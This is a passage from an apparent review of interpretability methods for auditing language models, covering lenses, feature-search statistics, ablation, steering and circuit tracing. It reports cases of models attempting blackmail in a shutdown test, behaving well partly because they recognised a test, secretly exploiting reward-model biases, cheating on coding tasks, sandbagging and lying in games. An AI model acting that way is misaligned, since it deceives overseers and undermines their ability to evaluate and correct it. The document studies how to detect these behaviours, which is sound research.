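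Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When "spider" is replaced with "ant" in the model's activations, it answers 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8", directly. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", and the swap simply put in a new answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

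Another test compared the readable part of an idea with the rest of it. The researchers built a direction for each intermediate idea without using the lens, by averaging the model's activations over several prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into a J-space part, which is a sum of up to 25 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from altering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder worked in 6 per cent of cases.

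The model doesn't need these words for everything. In one experiment, it read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read a question about the passage. It answered French when asked for the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so an observer couldn't tell from its presence alone whether the model was using it.

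Removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, over a wide enough band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them all in its activations.

### What a word in the readout means

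The interventions support the idea that these words often matter, but a single word can still mislead. When the model was reading a list of animals and had seen only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more animals, it contained nearly all 80 animals the researchers had prepared, including those the model had not read yet. An auditor should therefore treat "whale" in such a readout as a sign of the general subject, not as evidence that the model was thinking about a whale.

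Mentioning a concept in the prompt also put it into the readout in most trials, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. So if an auditor asks a model whether it is deceiving anyone, "deception" could easily appear in the readout because the auditor mentioned it. Generic prompts that don't mention the suspicion avoid this problem.

The readout can also reflect something the model is only imagining. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python, "python" rose in the readout. A separate measure of how the model represented the code itself, taken outside the J-space, hardly changed.

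### Translations in alignment tests

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on alignment tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs without intervention, and in 71 per cent of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

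The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Mentions of a test fell to 3 per cent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So recognising the test seems to have been one reason the model behaved well. It can't have been the main one, because the model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

They also examined a model from Marks and colleagues that secretly tries to please the reward models used in its training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 tokens at the start of its answers, even when it was only asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a control model, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model with the secret. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which words to count. Most of the other tokens were words such as "assistant" and "chat",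 and an auditor who didn't know the secret would have had to pick out the two relevant words.

The words' constant presence also looks like the traces that Minder and colleagues found. The same concern applies more directly to another model in the study, which was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, with its answer forced to begin with "I", the readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Those words were already common after training on the documents alone and became more common after reinforcement learning, so the readout partly reflected the later training. But an auditor who saw "fraud" in the list could not have told whether the model had learned to cheat or had only been trained on descriptions of cheating.

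### Content that has no word

Like searches by promoted words, these methods work poorly for concepts that take more than one token. In the email test, the Jacobian lens represents blackmail only as "black", which a reader could easily dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that end just before it, averaged the model's activations at that point, and adjusted the result to separate the word from the others. This "template lens" showed "blackmail" in full, and "photosynthesis" where the original lens showed only "phot".

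The template lens found long words about as reliably as short ones, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

Lists of words also leave out how ideas relate. "Leverage", "affair" and "executive" could describe a model that is planning blackmail or one that is worried about somebody else doing it. Some methods produce phrases or whole sentences instead. A natural-language autoencoder trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Because the two models train together, they can come to rely on details that help with the rebuilding but aren't true of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues consider such methods more expressive than theirs, but much more resource-intensive and more likely to invent content.

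Their own method for producing phrases, the "oracle lens", trains a model to propose them and accepts only reconstructions that are sums of template directions, which should limit this problem. For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug precisely. On average, it accounted for 31 per cent of the adjusted variance in the activations, leaving much untranslated.

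Some of what remains may have no natural translation. In the layers where the lens works, the J-space accounted for at most about 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with SAE features and found that at most about 15 per cent of a layer's features aligned with a few token directions, not counting features that produce the next token. Many of the other features handled routine tasks, such as tracking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

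The swaps showed that variance is a poor guide to importance, but the model does use some of this untranslated content. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, yet no number appeared in the readout. When the model was asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. Making the same swap while the model was only continuing the text did not change where it broke the line.

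Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of processing automatic, although they can't predict which tasks will be automatic. They point out that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic too if training reinforced it enough. A model that had to work out how to slant its summary of a bill would probably have some telling words in its readout, but a model that had slanted thousands of summaries in training might not.

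## Testing whether a search hit matters

A search of a model's internals can return hundreds of hits. Most of them will probably be irrelevant, even if the search is accurate, because relevant features are so rare.

Suppose 20 of the 65,536 features in a dictionary are relevant to a hidden behaviour. A search finds 15 of them but also wrongly returns 1 per cent of the other 65,516, or about 655 features. Only about 2 per cent of its 670 hits are relevant. For half the hits to be relevant, the search could wrongly return only about 0.02 per cent of the irrelevant features.

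Further tests quickly raise the share of hits that are relevant. If a test keeps 80 per cent of the relevant hits and 5 per cent of the irrelevant ones, 12 relevant and 33 irrelevant hits remain. Another equally good test would leave about 10 and 2, provided its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Checking a feature's label and checking its top passages don't count as two tests if the labelling model wrote the label from those passages.

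The main tests are listed here roughly in order of cost.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read random activating passages | The label fits only the strongest activations | Relevant text that the feature misses |
| Try counterexamples and paraphrases | The feature responds only to particular words | Other cues that the examples share |
| Compare with the model before fine-tuning | The hit has nothing to do with fine-tuning | What the change is for |
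| Compare with matched random features | Any similar feature would give the same result | Whether the label is right |
| Ablate the feature | The feature has no influence on the behaviour | Whether it does what its label suggests |
| Steer with the feature | The direction can't influence the behaviour | Whether the model normally uses it |

### Checking what activates the feature

An auditor can start by reading a random sample of the passages that activate the feature, because the top passages show only the extreme end of its range. If all 20 passages in a sample fit the label, up to about 14 per cent of all activating passages could still be off topic, at 95 per cent confidence (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). With 60 passages, this upper limit falls to about 5 per cent.

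Testing a feature on counterexamples and paraphrases takes a little more work, but Ma and colleagues' results suggest that many plausible features would fail. A deception feature that passes may still be responding to something else the auditor's example lies share, such as a confident tone.

If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, running the same texts through both versions also takes little compute. A feature that is equally active in both is probably responding to the text, not to anything the model learned in fine-tuning. The auditor still shouldn't discard it completely, because fine-tuning can change how later layers use a feature without changing its activity.

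### Correcting for thousands of comparisons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of points in the brain without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

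A search over SAE features has the same problem. In a small 2026 study posted on a forum, an independent researcher looked for features that distinguish concealment from confession. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a planted habit of exploiting flaws in reward models, and it had learned to hide this habit. For each of 3,573 prompts, the researcher ran two replies through the model, one that hid the habit and one that admitted it. The researcher then used a t-test on each of 65,536 features to check whether its average activation differed between the two kinds of reply by more than chance would explain.

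The usual threshold for such a test is a p-value of 0.05, which means that a feature with no real difference passes one time in twenty. Across 65,536 features, about 3,277 would pass by chance alone. The researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

With this threshold, the probability of even one false positive among all the features is at most 5 per cent. Forty-three features passed.

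One of the five features the post lists as passing has a p-value about six times too high to pass. The post also reports only 54 features with a p-value below 0.001, when chance alone should produce about 66 from the number of tests run. Presumably most features were inactive on these replies and gave no usable result.

Bonferroni is strict, and an auditor who plans to test the hits further may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

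p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the first k features. This aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted features to 5 per cent, so it misses fewer real differences.

A third option is to shuffle the texts between the two groups, repeat the search many times, and record the best score each time. A real hit should beat nearly all of these scores. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses 200 shuffles. Shuffling works even when features are strongly correlated, because each shuffle keeps the correlations intact.

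Each steering strength an auditor tries adds another comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the effects of steering in both directions looked significant at one strength, but neither remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Statistical correction only addresses differences that arise by chance. The 43 features seem to distinguish the two sets of replies, but the sets differ in more than honesty. One feature is most active on phrases like "As an AI language model", and another on praise such as "That's an excellent question". The researcher ran existing replies through the model, so these features may just detect phrases that are common in evasive answers.

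For one feature, the gap between concealing and confessing replies was 0.0168 in the fine-tuned model and about zero in the original Llama model. For the praise feature, the gap was 0.0398 in the fine-tuned model and 0.0200 in the original, so about half of it was there before fine-tuning. A fourth feature, which had failed the correction, had a larger gap in the original than in the fine-tuned model. The first feature is clearly the best lead, but its gap could partly reflect familiarity, because the developers apparently trained the fine-tuned model on the same pairs of replies. The researcher did no ablation or steering and made no causal claims.

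### Detecting deception without controlling it

A feature that passes all these tests may be a good detector and still have no effect on what the model does. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features that seem to be like this in *Among Us* (2025, presented at NeurIPS). They had language models play a text version of the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without giving themselves away. They gave the models the rules but didn't tell them how to deceive.

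They first tested linear probes, classifiers that score an activation with a weighted sum of its numbers. They trained the probes on material from outside the game, such as answers to factual questions after an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some probes scored above 0.95 on the game, even when given only a player's spoken statement. One probe scored just 0.653 on all actions without the accompanying reasoning, but most of those actions involve no speech.

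Golechha and Garriga-Alonso then took the features of Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B that best separated the honest answers from the dishonest ones, and tested them on the game. The feature labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" had an AUROC of 0.967, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" had 0.851. Of the other eight features listed, four scored exactly 0.500, which is what a feature that is never active would score. "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, so it tended to be more active for crewmates, possibly because they spent more time discussing who was lying. An auditor who chose between these features by label alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

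The probes used Microsoft's Phi-4 model and the SAE features used Llama, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The SAE test also used the player's role as the correct answer, and crewmates almost never lie. A feature that only tracks whether a player is an impostor would therefore score well, and the researchers acknowledge that their detectors could work for uninteresting reasons like this.

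*Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the two possibilities by using game data that include true statements by impostors and false statements by crewmates. Crewmates rarely lied, so all 1,616 of their false statements came from replaying a situation with an added instruction to say something false.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold where it flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. If deception is rare, an auditor needs a threshold at least that strict, because even a 1 per cent error rate can produce many wrong hits, such as the 655 above.

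Steering with the best SAE features did not make the impostors more honest. Small amounts of steering left their behavior unchanged, and larger amounts made them hallucinate. DeLeeuw and colleagues found something similar with Llama in their own game.

A feature can be good evidence of a state without causing the behaviour that goes with it. An impostor model presumably represents its role somewhere in its activations. That representation could both activate the honesty feature and, through other units, lead the model to lie. The feature would then vary with the lying, but turning it up or down would not change the other units. Alternatively, the feature may contribute to the lying, but too little for anyone to notice when it is changed alone.

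Another kind of steering does seem to affect honesty in this game. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty vector, which is not an SAE feature, to steer impostors based on the same Llama model. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49 per cent to 80 or 95 per cent, depending on the method. Win rates measure honesty only indirectly, but the result suggests that the earlier failure was due to the SAE features or the way the researchers applied them.

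### Removing a feature

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on a feature. The auditor subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation,

h_new = h − f_i d_i

where f_i is the feature's strength and d_i its direction, and lets the rest of the model run. Subtracting only this term is better than replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction has errors that could change the output by themselves.

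Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to compare features that detect something with features the model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements. They ranked its SAE features by how closely their directions matched a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

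Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation hadn't just made its output incoherent.

The difference was smaller on statements the researchers had not used to choose the features, at 12 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones. The shared features did not control honesty itself. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whatever the correct answer was.

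The 1 per cent figure for random features is a weak comparison because most features are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. A fairer control uses features that are active at the same position with similar strength, as Liu and Deng did in their ablations.

The effect of an ablation can also differ from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in token scores. Few features had a consistent effect, and consistency was especially rare among features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. These features would be expected to promote a different word each time. An auditor who averages the changes across prompts could see them cancel out and conclude that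 such a feature does nothing.

If ablation has no effect, the feature may still matter, because another part of the model may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a basic problem for causal methods. One response is to ablate several features at once.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features of a small Qwen model, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. They subtracted a fixed amount of each feature's direction, which is closer to negative steering than to ablation. Subtracting any one direction left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three sometimes filled the replies with placeholder codes, as in one reply headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

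The codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies when the original three features were changed, and in none of 360 replies for five other sets of three features, matched so that the total change was about the same size. The other sets made more of the replies degenerate than the original three did, but in different ways. Counting only damaged replies would therefore not have shown that the codes appeared only with the original set.

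### Adding a feature

Steering tests whether a feature's direction can produce the behaviour, and a quick preliminary test can save some of that work. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, boosted each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely its top promoted token became. They compared this output score with an input score, which measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match those it promotes.

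Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One Gemma feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering strongly with this feature made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Removing features with low output scores raised the average result on the AxBench steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Prompting the model without steering scored about 1.07.

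Features chosen by contrasting two sets of text often fail this kind of test. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) took the 300 features with the highest contrast scores in each of several conditions and filtered them by their effect on the output. Between 75 and 300 features passed in each condition.

When steering does change the behaviour, the auditor needs to know whether steering an unrelated feature would have done the same. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an experiment in which telling Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Turning down a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" recovered 24.7 per cent of the lost accuracy. Turning down a feature for probability word problems recovered 26.3 per cent, and turning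 up one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 per cent.

The two best results correspond to an accuracy of about 26 or 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. A model that systematically picks wrong answers scores below chance, and almost any disruption could raise its score to chance. Without the unrelated features for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that they had found the feature causing the poor performance.

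Random directions are another possible control, but they can have effects too. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), 69 to 85 per cent of random directions had no distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21 to 26 per cent of the selected features. The remaining random directions did something recognisable, so an auditor should compare a feature with many random directions of the same size, not just one.

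Even a specific and repeatable steering effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an illusion that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024, in which an intervention activates a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the model lies and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 without steering, but raising it would make later layers produce a lie. A feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2 is active on lies because of the first number, and steering with it causes lies because of the second, but neither number causes the model's ordinary lies.

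Ablation can fail in the same way. When the model lies, its activation is (1, 0), and removing the feature changes it to (0.5, −0.5). This changes the second number, which may change the output. Replacing the whole activation with one from an honest prompt avoids this, because the second number is 0 in both activations.

The size of the intervention also matters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the Qwen feature labelled as an AI disclaimer, disclaimers fell from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent of replies, and a contemplative voice that the label had not suggested took their place ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"). These replies passed a standard check for broken text, but only 12 of 96 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma left most of the text fluent. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent of replies, while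 the share in which the model called itself "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent.

Steering can also affect unrelated abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse on several benchmarks unrelated to refusal. An auditor who sees a model become less deceptive under steering should check that it can still do the task.

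Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict such problems before steering. For 300 features in each of four models, he measured whether the feature changed the token scores in a consistent direction across contexts, and how many other features it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, predicted both to some extent.

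Choosing features by these predictions made steering more consistent and less disruptive to other features in GPT-2 small. In Pythia 70M it reliably improved only consistency, in Llama 3.1 8B it reduced only the disruption, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so an auditor can't assume that a rule that worked on one model will work on another.

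## What circuit tracing adds and what it costs

If ablating a feature changes the model's answer, an auditor knows that the feature matters on that prompt, but not how its effect reaches the output. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find the intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method in detail.

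### Building an attribution graph

The method starts with transcoders, which imitate feed-forward blocks using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. The feature strengths a and the imitated output ŷ at layer ℓ are

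a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, the W's are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the difference between ŷ and the real output, and also penalises active features.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same concept over several consecutive layers. On one prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

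The imitation isn't exact, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add the missing part of each block's output back as an "error node", which has no interpretation, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at the values from the original model. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product,

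effect of s on t = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from its output directions to the input direction of the later feature t. The sum of these products is the input that feature t receives, before its threshold.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.5 from an error node. The Texas feature then supplies half of its input. Suppose also that the "say Austin" feature supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output token " Austin", and that the Texas feature supplies another 20 per cent directly. The total influence of the Texas feature on the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. For a whole graph, Ameisen and colleagues put these shares in a matrix S and add up the paths of every length:

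B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. A researcher then works out what each node responds to, names it, and groups the nodes that play the same role.

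The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change groups of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An auditor who searched the active features for "Texas" would find some. This could mean that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. But the model could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas features active only because Dallas is in Texas.

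The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the two groups together activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which look more like a memorised shortcut.

When the researchers pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they did the same to the "say a capital" features, the model stopped naming capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes worked too, but they had to activate the new features more strongly.

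These results are good evidence that "Texas" carries at least part of the answer. But Gurnee and colleagues did a very similar swap, replacing "spider" with "ant", without a graph. An auditor who already suspects that "Texas" is the intermediate step can therefore test it with less work. The graph is more useful for suggesting that step and for finding the shortcut beside it.

Some of the evidence from these tests is also not fully independent of the graph. Researchers intervene on a cross-layer transcoder over a range of layers and hold other activity fixed within that range, so any effects on features there automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

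### What the graph showed about a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model from Marks and colleagues that secretly tries to get high scores from reward models. Its training data included a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases, and it began to act on the others too.

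The researchers trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, and one of the features represents the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the topic. When they removed the dialogue format and kept only the questions, it was active in one of the 100, a request for a poem. The feature therefore seems to belong to the model's role as an assistant, and is probably not the kind of trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves on all text.

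A list of active features would include this feature in every conversation. That is a strong lead, but the list would look much the same whether or not the model was acting on a bias, and it wouldn't show how the feature led to any particular behaviour. The researchers made graphs for three biased answers to find out how the feature led to them.

| Biased answer | Main routes in the graph | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
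|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has just written | Bias and poetry features together activate features for adding to a finished text | Probability of the extra verse falls from about 48 to 12 per cent |
| Follows a list of law schools with advice to call 911 or to vote | Bias and law features together activate features for "remember", emergencies and voting | Advice to call 911 falls from 42 to 6 per cent, and advice to vote from 56 to 0 per cent |
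| Names chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Features for ordinary cooking promote "chocolate" strongly, and bias features promote it weakly | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

The graph for the soup answer is the most informative of the three. Training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and the model seems to have learned this partly as a simple habit that doesn't depend on its wider goal. An auditor with only the list of active features would probably have attributed the chocolate to the hidden goal. Suppressing the bias features wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because it changed the answer in all three cases.

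The researchers knew the model's secret before they started. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional study, which made it more likely to learn a feature for the biases. An outside auditor may have neither advantage.

### Errors in the names of nodes

A graph is only readable if its nodes are labeled, and these labels come from the same sort of evidence as those in a search index. To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its connections to other features. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

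The researchers also mislabelled a feature themselves while studying how the models add numbers. From its example passages, they thought it was for sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could catch the error because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and they could check the feature on all of them. Nobody can check every kind of refusal or deception this way, so a graph of deceptive behaviour could easily contain similar errors that nobody notices.

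Even a correct label may not describe what a feature does on a particular prompt. When the smaller model in the study completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features for the word "digital" were active. They mattered only because "digital" starts with "D", which an auditor would learn from their connections, not their labels. Similarly, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, but the law is irrelevant to the answer.

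Features can also be too narrow for the role an auditor has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. To deal with this, they group related features by hand, which takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement. Narrow features also affect searches by label or promoted word, since any single hit may cover only some of the relevant cases.

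### Using circuits to write better labels

Connections between features can also improve the labels themselves. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use them in CircuitLens, their method for context-dependent features. The usual labelling pipeline shows where a feature is active, but the cause may be a word much earlier in the passage. CircuitLens estimates how much each earlier token s contributed to a feature at token t through each attention head:

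contribution = (attention from t to s) × (match between what the head copies from s and the feature's input direction)

It keeps only the tokens with unusually large contributions and hides the rest of the passage from the labelling model. It also marks which of the model's next 15 tokens the feature influenced.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on words from passages with no obvious common theme. The contributing tokens show that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite, with words such as "this" or "former". Another feature, in layer 21, is active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly makes the model write phrases like "the basis of" and "based on", an effect that a label drawn only from its activating tokens would mostly miss.

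CircuitLens also groups a feature's activating passages by the circuits behind them and describes each group separately. The average was about one group per feature in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7, so a single label for a feature in the middle of the model may be covering several different causes. (The number of groups depends on the clustering settings, and the researchers think better settings could help.)

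Labels made this way from 24 million tokens were competitive with ordinary labels made from 2.3 billion, and sometimes better, and far fewer of them were extremely unclear. The method still needs a labelling model, and tracing a feature's effect on the output takes a forward and a backward pass for every new token. None of the labels was good at predicting what happens when a researcher steers with the feature, perhaps because changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect.

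The most promising use for an auditor may be finding what triggers a hidden behaviour. If a feature for praising a country were active only when the user had mentioned a passport several sentences earlier, the passages that activate it might look unrelated, but CircuitLens could identify "passport" as the common cause.

### Circuits made of neurons

The transcoder is an expensive part of circuit tracing, and it may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built circuits from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with circuits built from SAE features. They scored a circuit C by

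faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the units under study replaced by their average activations. To calculate m(C), the researchers replace everything outside the circuit. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for ∅ and 3.6 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else should bring the same ratio close to zero.

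The test was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of feed-forward blocks instead of the neurons inside them. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests.

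Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment. The tracing returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic labels. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering each group changed the model's top answer, with one exception. Across 50 questions of this kind, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

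The match between the two models is less striking because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by their labels. The steering results are better evidence because they don't depend on the names. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, so a label search for "Dallas" could have missed it.

Tracing circuits through neurons avoids having to train an auxiliary model for each new version of the audited model. It also leaves no error nodes for missing parts of the feed-forward blocks. But the circuits are still hard to read. In the verb test, a circuit needed around 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80 per cent faithfulness, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

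### The hours and the hardware

Transcoders take a lot of resources to build. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder also needs more storage per feature than an ordinary one, because each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it can write to. With 17 layers and the same number of features at each, the average feature needs nine output vectors instead of one. Like an SAE, a transcoder is specific to one model, so the model with the hidden goal needed its own.

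Public tools can now reduce this work for auditors of some small open models, who may not have to train anything. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced open transcoders and a joint review of circuit tracing by several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia's interface can produce graphs for small open models such as Qwen3 4B, and users can steer features from within the graph.

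Reading the graphs still takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer. They found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent evidence from 50 generic prompts for each model. At one to two hours per graph, a researcher would need 50 to 100 hours to graph all the prompts for one model, and perhaps a dozen of the graphs would be useful. A search over the same prompts would take minutes of computing. So an auditor needs a way to choose which prompts to graph, and a search is an obvious candidate.

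### What the graph leaves out

The error nodes are one reason so many graphs disappoint. They have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, and the best one for the smaller model about 12 per cent. Without the corrections for each prompt, the smaller model's transcoder gives the same top token as that model only half the time, on a set of prompts that excludes very easy predictions.

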